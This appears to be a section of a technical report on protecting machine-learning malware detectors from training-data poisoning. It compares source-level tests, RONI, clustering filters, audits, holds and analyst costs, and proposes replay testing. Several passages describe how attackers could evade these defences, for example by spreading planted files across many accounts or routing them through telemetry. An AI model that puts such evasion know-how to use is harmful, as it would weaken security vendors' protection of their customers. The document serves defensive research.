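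Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, tested a defence against the clean-label backdoor on 60,000 files from EMBER. The defence grouped similar benign files into clusters and picked out the suspicious clusters. The researchers compared discarding these clusters with keeping them but replacing the values of their most important features with values from files that seemed clean. The table shows the attack success rate for a decision-tree model.

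| Poisoning ratio | No defence | Suspicious clusters discarded | Suspicious clusters altered and kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 24.5% | 6.2% | 25.7% |
| 1% | 34.3% | 7.0% | 25.1% |
| 2% | 59.4% | 21.0% | 68.2% |
| 4% | 98.7% | 6.2% | Not reported |

Discarding the clusters worked much better than keeping them in altered form. Altering them barely helped, and at a ratio of 2% the attack succeeded more often than with no defence. The figures are averages of a few runs, so small differences mean little. Altering a file isn't the same as giving it less weight, but either way the suspicious file still influences the model.

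Discarding the clusters was safer than altering them, but the model then raised false alarms on more benign files, about 2.1% compared with about 1.6%. Both rates are far above the 0.1% that a vendor can accept, so the difference at a realistic alarm threshold is unknown.

### Testing a source as a group

A single file from a new partner feed cannot show whether the feed as a whole makes the detector better or worse. Baracaldo and colleagues designed a test for this. It assumes that an attacker can corrupt some sources but not all of them, so the planted samples share some part of their origin.

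If the vendor has a reference set, the test works as follows:

1. Choose a provenance feature, such as the partner, the device or the upload account, and group the untrusted samples by it.
2. Train one model on all the untrusted samples and another on all of them except one group.
3. Measure the accuracy of both models on the reference set.
4. If the model trained without the group is more accurate, drop the group for good.
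5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each remaining group.

#### Testing without a reference set

Without a reference set, the vendor has to test the models on untrusted data. It randomly splits each group in half, one half for training and one for evaluation. To test a group, it again trains one model with the group and one without, but it also removes the group's files from the evaluation data. If the model trained without the group does better on the remaining evaluation data, the vendor drops both halves of the group.

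Baracaldo and colleagues use a small simulation to show why a suspect source's data must also be removed from the evaluation set. They generated 200 genuine points on a line, with those below zero mostly in class 0 and those above it mostly in class 1. A corrupt source then added 10 points at 10 and 20 points at 1, all wrongly labelled class 0. These points pushed the model's boundary up to 2.84. Removing them from training brought it back to −0.20, close to the correct value.

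The repaired model was clearly better, but its measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the evaluation set still contained some of the planted points at 1. The poisoned model predicted their wrong labels and the repaired one didn't, so the repair looked like a mistake. When the researchers also removed the source's points from the evaluation set, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%, and the test correctly identified the source as corrupt. A vendor can make this correction only if it has recorded which evaluation files came from which source.

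#### Comparison with a test of single samples

An older method, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), tests one sample at a time. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues developed it for email in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008). They trained a spam filter on 20 messages, with and without the message under test, and measured the change in errors on 50 others. They did this five times for each message and averaged the results.

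RONI caught every email stuffed with a whole dictionary of ordinary words to make the filter block legitimate mail in general, and it flagged no ordinary spam. But it couldn't recognise emails designed to make the filter block one particular future message, because their effect didn't show up in the messages used for testing.

Baracaldo and colleagues compared their group test with a later version of RONI that has a calibration step. They used artificial data with two features and two classes, which came from simulated devices. The table shows the final model's accuracy in some of their tests. Random guessing would score 50%.

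| Samples per device | Devices corrupted | No defence | Group test | Calibrated RONI | All planted samples removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 68.4% | 80.2% | 73.5% | 87.3% |
| 10 | 30% | 50.0% | 66.5% | 50.0% | 88.8% |
| 50 | 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 89.0% | 93.1% |
| 50 | 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 50.6% | 92.6% |
| 70 | 10% | 87.8% | 88.0% | 90.1% | 92.9% |
| 70 | 30% | 51.0% | 72.8% | 52.2% | 93.0% |

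The group test did far better than RONI when 30% of the devices were corrupt. With 10% corrupt and larger groups, RONI did better, and with 50 samples per device the group test was worse than no defence. Baracaldo and colleagues conclude that a vendor must choose the group size carefully, because wrongly dropping a large honest group is very harmful. The result at 10% is a concern for malware vendors, since they would normally expect only a small share of their sources to be corrupt.

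The group test also needs enough trusted data. In another experiment on the artificial data, it did better than no defence only when it had at least 120 trusted samples, and with 280 it came close to removing all the planted samples. When the researchers repeated the comparison with images of handwritten digits, the group test needed fewer trusted samples than RONI. It is also faster. RONI has to train at least one model for every sample, which is impossible with 100 million files, while the group test needs only about 40 models for a vendor with 40 feeds.

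#### Calibration and collusion

Dropping a group whenever accuracy improves without it is too strict, because accuracy varies by chance. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues added a calibration step in a follow-up paper, *Detecting Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning in IoT Environments*. They repeatedly left out a group-sized set of trusted samples and measured how much the model's accuracy changed. They then dropped a real group only if its effect exceeded the average of those changes by more than one standard deviation.

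Even that limit is low for a malware vendor. If the chance effects follow a normal distribution, about 16% of honest sources, or six out of 40, exceed it. A limit of two standard deviations would wrongly drop about one honest source in 40 but would miss more corrupt ones.

Without a reference set, two corrupt sources can make each other look useful. In a simulation like the earlier one, source A planted 40 points at 5 and source B planted 40 at 2.5, all with the wrong label. Together they moved the boundary to 4.54. Removing A lowered accuracy from 89% to 78% because the model no longer matched B's false labels, so A looked useful. The test could still catch B, so the remedy is to retest every source whenever one fails. With 40 sources, this can take up to about 1,600 comparisons instead of 40.

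In the follow-up's experiments with handwritten digits and no reference set, the test helped only when less than a quarter of the data was poisoned. The vendor should therefore use a reference set if it has one. Baracaldo and colleagues also suggest, but didn't test, a variant that suits new feeds. The vendor trains one model on trusted data alone and another on the same data plus the new feed, and rejects the feed if the second model does worse. The feed can stay in quarantine during the test.

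### Why the test may show nothing on malware

In these experiments, a corrupt device sent only poisoned samples, and the attacker wanted to lower the model's overall accuracy. Neither is likely in a malware feed. Suppose a partner supplies 300,000 files, of which an attacker planted 600. Removing the feed also removes 299,400 genuine files, so the model probably gets worse without it and the feed passes the test.

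Yang and colleagues' experiments showed that targeted attacks also hardly change overall accuracy. If an attacker makes the detector flag one harmless program among 10,000 files in the reference set, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. If the program isn't in the reference set, accuracy may not fall at all.

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* reports tests of RONI against such an attack on Android malware detection. The attack was meant to get one chosen malicious app past the detector, and it succeeded about half the time with an average of 77 planted apps. The researchers tried RONI on 97 successful attacks, leaving out those for which it took too long to run, and it undid none of them. A version called tRONI, which starts from a known misclassified app and looks for training samples that change the verdict on it, undid 15% of the attacks. A third test, which uses votes from models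 trained on different periods, rejected the entire training set.

The planted apps escaped detection because each had little effect by itself, and they changed the verdict only in combination. Testing them together should work better, provided the vendor can put them in the same group.

#### Attackers with many accounts

An attacker can defeat the group test by spreading the planted files over many upload accounts. If the vendor groups files by account and 100 planted files come from 100 accounts, each group contains only one planted file, and the test is no better than RONI.

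For vendors with many small groups, the follow-up paper suggests training on 10 to 20 randomly chosen groups, with and without the group under test, so that a small group's effect is easier to see. But if 100 of 10,000 accounts belong to the attacker, 20 randomly chosen accounts would include only 0.2 of the attacker's on average, so the test would usually examine one planted file without the others that make it harmful.

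The vendor can use broader groups instead, such as all accounts that opened in the same week and upload through the same tool. Baracaldo and colleagues propose combining several provenance features in this way. Broader groups are more likely to contain the whole attack, but they contain more genuine files, which hide its effect.

Another option is to ignore accounts and group files by content, as Severi and colleagues did in their 2024 study. They first considered training one model for each cluster. This often identified the poisoned clusters, but some experiments produced more than 1,000 of them. They then developed a faster method:

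1. Choose the 16 features that best separate malware from goodware, and cluster the benign files by those features.
2. Train a model on the largest cluster and all the malware.
3. Measure the model's loss on every other cluster, add the 5% of clusters with the lowest loss to the training set, and retrain.
4. Repeat until 80% of the clusters are in the training set, and treat the rest as suspicious.

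The method assumes that the largest cluster is clean and that planted files form small clusters unlike the rest. It needs no reference set, but unusual goodware can form such clusters too, so a hospital's in-house program may end up in the last fifth with the planted files. *Like Oil and Water* (2025) found the same problem in methods meant to protect small legitimate groups, which have difficulty distinguishing those groups from poison. An attacker could also keep the planted files from clustering together by including some unimportant features in the pattern, though Severi and colleagues expect that this would make the attack less effective.

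### Measuring changed verdicts

A vendor can compare the two models' verdicts file by file instead of comparing their overall accuracy. This doesn't require labels, so the vendor can use any file whose features it has, including recent files from customers' machines.

Suppose the vendor trains a model without Partner C's files and runs it on 50,000 programs that customers use. Its verdict differs from the full model's on 26 of them. The vendor then retrains without random sets of the same number of files and finds that 20 to 30 verdicts change each time, so 26 is normal. But nine of the 26 programs are versions of the same VPN client, and the full model labels all nine malicious while the model trained without Partner C's files labels them benign. In the random trials, no single product accounted for more than two changes. The vendor therefore has a reason to quarantine Partner C's files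 that resemble the VPN client and give them to an analyst.

The list should include the programs that an attacker would most like to have blocked, such as security products, banking software and parts of the operating system. It should also include common malware, in case an attacker is trying to get it past the detector. An attack on a small company's program may still go unnoticed if that program isn't on the list.

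Checking for changed verdicts also won't reveal a backdoor before somebody uses it, because none of the listed files contains the pattern that triggers it. The vendor could look for one by copying common combinations of feature values from a source's goodware into the feature lists of known malware. If the model then classifies the malware as benign, the combination may trigger a backdoor. It may also be a real sign of goodware that the model relies on too much, which the vendor would want to fix as well.

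#### Tracing an error back to its source

When a customer reports a wrong verdict, the vendor can start from that file and look for the training samples that caused the error. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for doing this. The method divides the training data into clusters and, for one cluster at a time, removes that cluster's influence from the model. If the model's confidence in the wrong verdict does not fall, the method rules out that cluster. It then divides the remaining clusters further and repeats the process.

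*Poison Forensics* reports that over 98.4% of the samples its system flagged were planted, and that the system found at least 96.8% of all planted samples. According to lecture slides from Northeastern University, the tests included four image tasks and one malware task, a clean-label backdoor on EMBER. The method may not work against more sophisticated attacks, according to the slides, because it assumes that the reported file and the planted files affect the model in similar ways. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (2024) found that this method and a similar one were less accurate on unbalanced training data, which could be a problem for a vendor with much more malware than goodware.

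Tracing comes too late to prevent the first error, but it can identify the source to quarantine. If 95 of 100 traced files came from one partner, the vendor should stop training on that partner's new files and review the old ones.

### How many files an audit must cover

A random audit has to be very large to find planted files. If a share *p* of the files is planted, a random selection of *n* files contains at least one planted file with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or roughly 3/*p*.

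| Share of files planted | Files to examine for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.06% | 4,992 |
| 0.004% | 74,892 |

The analysts have to examine about 5,000 files if 0.06% are planted, the share that Yang and colleagues used for each target in their strongest attack. If the share is 0.004%, as in their weakest attack, the analysts have to examine almost 75,000, and 5,000 files would have only an 18% chance of including a planted one.

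An analyst can find a planted file without recognising it as part of an attack. If 0.06% of a source's files are planted, a selection of 5,000 contains three of them on average. If another 1% of the source's labels are wrong by accident, the selection also contains about 50 ordinary mistakes. An analyst who only corrects these 53 labels leaves the other planted files in the training set. Analysts should therefore look up the near-duplicates and submitters of every mislabelled file, and check whether other files with the same history have the same mistake.

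Random selection is also an inefficient way to find planted files. The vendor should still audit a random sample to estimate ordinary error rates, but it should also send analysts files that are more likely to matter, such as one or two from each fast-growing cluster and those that resemble a program whose verdict changed.

Even an audit of every file would miss a clean-label backdoor, because all of its labels are correct.

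## What the controls cost and how to tell whether they pay

The controls burden a vendor every day, even when nobody attacks it. Analysts have to verify labels, and some clean files never reach the model. The controls also cause delays and require staff.

### A feed of 100,000 files a day

Suppose, for illustration, that a vendor collects 100,000 public samples a day and an attacker has planted 100 of them. These numbers give a rough idea of which controls are expensive.

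A 30-day hold on every file keeps 3 million files waiting. Their features need little storage. Each file has 2,568 numbers at four bytes each, or about 10 kilobytes, so the whole queue takes about 31 gigabytes. Scanning each file on three consecutive days to remove glitches takes 300,000 scans a day, and the aggregator may charge for them. The main drawback is that the model can't be trained on any file until at least a month after it arrives.

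Analysts are expensive. If the vendor sends them 1% of its 100,000 daily files and each takes ten minutes, the work comes to about 167 hours a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts. Files also arrive at weekends, so the vendor needs about 30 analysts working five days a week. If it picks the files at random, the analysts will see an average of one planted file a day. Sandboxes are a cheaper first check. Severi and colleagues ran each program for up to 120 seconds, and at that limit 139 sandboxes could run all 100,000 files in a day.

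The main drawback of the three-model committee that Dolejš and colleagues tested is lost data. It stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered planted files and kept 84.5% of clean ones. At those rates, it would stop 96 of the day's planted files along with about 15,500 clean ones, or roughly 160 clean files for each planted one. Checking everything it stopped would take 325 analysts, so the vendor would have to discard most of these files unseen. About four planted files would still get through each day, or more than 130 in a month.

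Much of that loss brings very little protection. The committee member that examines a file's structure caught 94.2% of the planted files alone. In a separate test, it misclassified 4.8% of goodware as malware, while the member that examines byte distributions misclassified 17.6%. The structure model alone would stop about 4,800 clean files a day if the whole feed were goodware, and it would miss only one or two more planted files than the committee. This comparison is rough because the committee's figure for clean files comes from a different measurement. A committee may hold up better against an attacker who knows about the structure model.

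Filters look more efficient in experiments than they would in this feed, because experiments use a higher share of planted files. In the work by Severi and colleagues, planted files made up about 2% of the benign class, and the isolation forest removed about two genuine files for each planted one in the stronger attack. If only one file in a thousand were planted, a filter with the same error rates would remove about 38 genuine files for each planted one. Against the stealthy attack, it would remove almost 900.

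Verified examples can make a filter more precise, but verifying them takes time. *SAGE* (2026), a study of how to clean poisoned training data, reports that filters without verified examples tend to discard a lot of clean data. Among defences that do use them, it lists some that need only 100 and one that uses a fifth of the training set by default. Verifying 100 files at ten minutes each takes 17 hours. A fifth of 100 million files is too many to verify. Even 0.5% would take about 42 person-years at that rate, and the accuracy of that defence fell from roughly 0.9 to 0.7 as the verified share shrank towards 0.5%.

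The table gives the daily cost of each control for the example feed.

| Control | Labels to verify | Clean files lost | Delay | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | None | None | None | Engineers to build and maintain them |
| Low weight for public uploads | About 300 per source, once | None, but each file counts for less | None | 50 hours per source |
| Cap on near-duplicates | None | None, but extra variants count for less | None | Little |
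| 30-day hold on every file | None | Files whose labels stay unclear | 30 days | Little |
| Analysts check 1% | 1,000 | None | Hours | 21 people |
| Committee filter | A trusted set to train it | About 15,500 | None | 325 people to check every stopped file |

The trusted set in the last row requires a lot of data. Dolejš and colleagues trained their committee on a separate set half as large as the detector's own training data.

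### How many expert labels to buy

A few expert labels can greatly improve a detector if they go to the right files. The standard evidence is an old study, *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2015). It simulated a detector retrained weekly, using 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. When the antivirus engines labeled a file malware, the system accepted that label. It sent experts the remaining files that its own model rated most suspicious, except those suspicious enough to label automatically.

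At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the detector caught 72% of malware without expert labels, 77% with 10 labels a day and 89% with 80 a day. When the system instead chose the files with the least certain classifications for experts to label, a common method, detection was 17 percentage points lower at a stricter alarm threshold.

The study simulated expert review by revealing the label that the engines gave a file at least eight months after it first appeared. Real analysts make mistakes, so the researchers also simulated a reviewer who recognised 90% of malware and wrongly flagged 5% of goodware. Detection was then 82%, still ten percentage points higher than with no reviews.

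Eighty reviews a day would cover a smaller share of a larger feed. The data contained about 1,200 new programs a day, so the reviews covered nearly 7% of them. Covering the same share of 100,000 files a day would take about 6,600 reviews, or 138 analysts. Miller and colleagues accept that more training data may require more reviews for the full benefit, but they point out that a vendor can choose to train on only part of its data.

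Later papers use the number 80 differently. *TESSERACT* (Kan, McFadden and colleagues, 2024) cites it as the number of files an average company can label by hand in a day, while *SEED* (Amalapuram, Shresta and colleagues, 2026) gives about 80 a day as the output of one analyst. At *SEED*'s rate, each file would take six minutes, and checking 1% of the example feed would take 13 people instead of 21. A vendor should time its own analysts before budgeting for them.

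Newer studies also find that the first few labels help the most. Kan and colleagues trained the Android malware detector Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. Its average F1 score over those years was 0.50 without updates and 0.79 with monthly retraining on all 201,490 new apps. Using labels for just 1% of the new apps, 1,993 in total, raised the score to 0.63 and so gave nearly half of the improvement.

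In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on 1.5 million Windows programs from the EMBER collections. They trained on the first month's files, then added a share of each later month's files with correct labels. The table shows the average share of malware detected at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Share of new files added | Files chosen at random | Best selection method |
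|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6% | 56.6% |
| 1% | 67.0% | 69.0% |
| 2% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| 5% | 75.1% | 79.6% |
| 10% | 79.0% | 85.5% |
| All | 86.7% | 86.7% |

With 10% of the labels, the best method came within about a percentage point of full labelling. But 10% of the example feed is still 10,000 files a day, which would take 208 analysts. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026), which studies detectors that adapt to new malware from few labels, says that neither manual reverse-engineering nor sandbox analysis scales. A vendor will still take most labels from antivirus engines and use its analysts where the engines are likely to be wrong.

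#### Cheaper reviewers

Language models can take over some of the reviewing. *Cost-Aware Hierarchical Multi-Agent Ransomware Detection and Family Attribution* (2026) describes a ransomware detector that consulted one on 31.1% of 12,439 cases. This roughly doubled the average cost per case and increased the average decision time from 0.1 to 6.6 seconds, but raised the F1 score by only 0.0041. The delay hardly matters for training data, since eight such systems running in parallel could process 100,000 files a day. The small gain is a better reason to doubt that consulting the model is worthwhile, although the detector already did well and had little room to improve.

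A cheap reviewer can also create work for expensive ones. *TRIAGE-CPG* (2026) compared language models at sorting Windows programs and found that the models that caught more malware also sent many more benign files on for further analysis. It adds that clearing a malicious file by mistake is hard to undo because the file leaves the analysis queue. In a training pipeline, that file would then join the benign samples.

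Letting the detector label new files itself costs almost nothing but can backfire. When Minnei and colleagues retrained their Windows detector only on its own most confident verdicts, detection fell from 56.6% to between 47% and 52%, worse than with no retraining. Li and Bertino (2025) had more success in *LFreeDA* by training on labelled and unlabelled files together and discarding doubtful labels. Their method matched others that received 300 correct labels. Any such method can also make poisoning worse, because a poisoned detector will give the attacker's next files the labels the attacker wants.

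### What late and missing files cost

How much a 30-day hold reduces detection performance depends on how fast the detector ages. In tests by Kan and colleagues, Drebin's average F1 score was 0.75 in the first three months after training and 0.74 in months 7 to 9, then fell to 0.62 in months 10 to 12 and 0.50 in months 13 to 15. Windows detectors aged more slowly. One trained on three months of EMBER data averaged 0.80 over the following 21 months. For a Windows vendor, training data that is a month older should therefore make little difference on average.

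The average does not show the effect on new malware. Suppose a vendor retrains on the first of every month and a new family appears on 20 March. The April model could learn from it without a hold, but a 30-day hold keeps the first samples out of training until 19 April, so the May model is the first that can use them. The vendor can block the known files by hash in the meantime, but customers have less protection against new variants. *ADAPT* (2025), a study of malware detectors that label their own training data, likewise warns that waiting for labels leaves users exposed to new threats for longer.

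Late labels are expensive too. Miller and colleagues measured detection at one false alarm per hundred and varied when correct labels became available for training:

| Correct labels available | Malware detected |
|---|---|
| Only when somebody happened to resubmit the file | 76% |
| Four weeks after the file appeared | 80% |
| One week after | 84% |
| Immediately | 92% |

Getting correct labels three weeks sooner improved the result by four percentage points. The improvement would be smaller in practice because some malware stays undetected for much longer than four weeks. The files in this experiment also entered training immediately under provisional labels, whereas a hold would have kept them out.

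Amalapuram and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect of a hold. Their detector stores past samples and retrains on them repeatedly, so a wrong label in the store does repeated damage. They flipped some labels in a set of Android apps and delayed adding new samples to the store. With 20% of labels flipped and no delay, the detector scored 0.683 out of 1 on later malware. The score was 0.895 with a delay of one month, 0.897 with three and 0.889 with eleven. These last three scores differ by less than the variation between runs, so one month gave all of the measurable benefit.

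That result favours a short hold, but the design assumes that labels settle during the delay. The flipped labels were also random errors, whereas an attacker who has found a reliable way to fool the engines may still be fooling them a month later.

#### Files that never reach the model

The random selections in Minnei and colleagues' experiment also give an idea of how much discarding data lowers detection. Leaving out 90% of new files at random lowered it from 86.7% to 79.0%. Leaving out 15.5% at random, the same share that the committee filter stops, should therefore lower detection much less.

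But a vendor may lose more detection by discarding its 15% most doubtful files than the random figures imply, because a filter doesn't choose at random. It stops files on which its models give different results, and quarantine holds files whose labels are in doubt. The best selection methods in the table pick much the same kind of file, one that is difficult for the current model, because training on such files improves the model most. Having analysts label some of the doubtful files would recover part of the loss and might also expose an attack.

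A filter that removes mostly goodware can increase false alarms because it raises the share of malware in the training data. When Kan and colleagues raised that share from about 10% to 55% for the Drebin detector, it missed 21% fewer malicious apps over four years of tests but produced nearly four times as many false alarms (12,053 instead of 3,201). After adding such a filter, the vendor has to reset the alarm threshold, or it may mistake the effect of the changed balance for better detection.

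### Whose files go first

Any rule that favours familiar files works against small developers, uncommon languages and new releases. A two-person company's accounting tool may have only 40 customers, so it may never appear on the three devices that a strict telemetry rule requires. A program with Icelandic menus will look unusual next to a reference set built from popular English software. Even a large developer's new release starts with no history.

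One false alarm can lead to another. The detector flags the accounting tool because its training data included nothing similar. The false alarm makes the tool's label doubtful, so the vendor keeps the tool out of training, and the detector flags the next version too. The developer loses sales and its customers lose access to their accounts, while the vendor may get only a few complaints.

The vendor's usual test figures won't show whether a control causes more false alarms on uncommon software. Suppose such software makes up 2% of the goodware on customers' machines, and a new control raises the false alarm rate on it from 0.1% to 1%. The overall rate rises only from 0.1% to 0.118%, which looks like noise. The vendor should therefore report both false alarms and the share of files its controls exclude separately for small developers, for each language and for releases less than a month old.

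Correcting the imbalance needn't cost much. If the vendor divides uncommon goodware into 50 groups and has analysts verify 20 files from each group every month, the work takes about 167 hours, roughly one full-time job. The vendor can also let small developers submit releases directly. Attackers could register a company and submit files the same way, so the vendor should check who is behind each account and limit how much each account can contribute.

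### What researchers have measured

Whether the controls are worth using depends on how much protection they give, and there is little direct evidence on that. The table compares the main controls against three kinds of attack. "Measured" means somebody tested the control against that kind of attack on malware data. "Reasoned" means the entry is inferred from how the attack works or from experiments on something else.

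| Control | Clean-label backdoor | Altered malware labelled benign | Many mislabelled variants of one program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low weight for weak sources | Reasoned: weakens the attack until the attacker uploads more | Reasoned: weakens the attack until the attacker uploads more | Reasoned: helps if trusted sources have the same program |
| Cap on near-duplicates | Reasoned: no effect if the files are different programs | Reasoned: little effect if the files are different programs | Reasoned: may cut success from 92% to between 56% and 70% |
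| 30-day hold and rescan | Reasoned: no effect, because the labels are correct | Reasoned: helps if engines correct their verdicts | Reasoned: helps if engines correct their verdicts |
| Filter on file content | Measured: the isolation forest removed between 2.9% and all of the planted files | Measured: stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered files | Measured: success stayed between 82% and 87% |
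| Retraining without one source | Reasoned: little effect, because accuracy hardly changes | Reasoned: helps if much of the source is corrupt | Reasoned: little effect on accuracy, but changed verdicts may show it |
| Vote among monthly models | Reasoned: helps against short attacks | Reasoned: helps against short attacks | Reasoned: helps against short attacks |
| Provenance records | Reasoned: help to remove the files after discovery | Reasoned: help to remove the files after discovery | Reasoned: help to remove the files after discovery |

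The only measured entries are in the row for content filters, which don't use provenance. Most of the defences that Yang and colleagues tried worked by removing the most suspicious 5% of each class, a loss of more than 8,000 files from their training set.

Yang and colleagues recommend recording each sample's provenance and separating public submissions from trusted collections, but they tested neither step. No later study appears to have measured the effect of provenance records on a malware detector. The nearest evidence comes from Baracaldo and colleagues, who studied groups of simulated devices using artificial data and handwritten digits. A vendor therefore has to test its own controls to learn what they achieve.

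### Replaying attacks through the pipeline

A replay test runs known attacks through a private copy of the vendor's pipeline, with the controls on and off:

1. Choose a past period whose labels have since settled, and rebuild the data as it stood on each training date.
2. Add planted files to the copied arrival log, with only the sightings and dates that a real attacker could have produced. Do this separately for public uploads, telemetry, partner feeds and honeypots.
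3. Train one model with all controls off and one with all of them on. Then switch off one control at a time, to find out what each adds to the others.
4. Repeat all of this without any planted files, to find out what the controls cost when nobody attacks.
5. Test every model on telemetry from the following weeks, and record the attack success rate, the detection rate and the false alarm rate.
6. Change the attack in response to the controls and start again.

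In the first step, the test data should have the best labels available today, but the training data must have only the labels that existed at the time. When Miller and colleagues trained on later labels, measured detection at a false alarm rate of 0.5% rose from 72% to 91%. Training on later labels would also make a hold look useless, since the labels would already be correct when the files arrived.

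The vendor can use existing attacks instead of creating new ones, drawing on published collections, such as the nearly 78,000 altered files from Košťál and Jureček, and anything it kept from its own incidents. *SAGE* points out that investigations produce examples of both planted and clean files, but existing defences keep only the clean ones. The vendor should never send the test files to a public service, where other vendors might collect and train on them.

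The test must be large enough to detect the differences that matter. With 60 target programs and a success rate near 50%, chance alone can shift the result by about 13 percentage points either way. A false alarm rate of 0.1% produces about 100 alarms, give or take about 20, on 100,000 benign programs. For the small groups discussed earlier, the vendor may have to combine several months of telemetry.

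#### Letting the attacker adapt

A control that stops last year's attack may only lead the attacker to try a different one. *Trident* (2026), a study of malware detection with language models, cites research reporting that malware developers already revise their code until public scanners stop detecting it. The replay should therefore include an attacker who knows the controls and has a fixed budget of money and time.

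Suppose an attacker wants the detector to misjudge one program and needs 100 planted variants. With the controls off, the attack succeeds 90% of the time. With them on, the test gives these invented results:

| Attacker's plan | Added cost | Success with controls on |
|---|---|---|
| 100 public uploads in one week | None | 15% |
| 2,000 public uploads in one week | A few hours | 25% |
| 100 public uploads over a year | A year's wait | 50% |
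| 100 files through telemetry | $150 and six months | 60% |

The $150 follows from the telemetry limits described earlier, under which three devices must report each file and each device can contribute ten files a month. Five rented machines are enough for 100 files. The same limits raised the price of a 6,000-file backdoor to $9,000, so they are a much weaker obstacle to an attack on one program.

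The controls cut the success rate from 90% to 15% under the first plan, but an attacker who can wait six months still succeeds 60% of the time. A vendor that tested only the first plan would therefore overestimate its controls. It should report the 60% figure together with the added expense and delay for the attacker, because some attackers will give up when either rises. If telemetry is now the weakest channel, stricter rules for public uploads will only exclude more data.

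#### Finding the break-even point

Nobody knows how often attackers try to poison a given vendor's training data, so the vendor can't calculate an expected saving. It can calculate how often attacks would have to happen for the controls to pay:

break-even attacks per year = yearly cost of the controls / (reduction in success rate × loss from one successful attack)

Suppose a successful attack costs the vendor $20 million in refunds, repairs and lost customers. Provenance records, source weights and caps together cost $300,000 a year and reduce the success rate of the best adapted attack from 90% to 70%. They break even at 0.3 / (0.2 × 20) = 0.075 attempted attacks a year, or about one every 13 years. Adding 30 analysts costs another $2.7 million a year and lowers the success rate from 70% to 60%. As a defence against poisoning, the analysts pay for themselves only if there are at least 1.35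 attempted attacks a year.

These amounts are invented too, and the calculation leaves out losses that fall on other people, such as the developers of wrongly flagged software. It also undervalues the analysts, whose labels improve the detector even when nobody is attacking. In the simulation by Miller and colleagues, 80 reviews a day raised detection by 17 percentage points with no attack. A vendor should count most of what it spends on analysts as a cost of ordinary detection, and only the extra work for suspicious sources as a cost of provenance controls.
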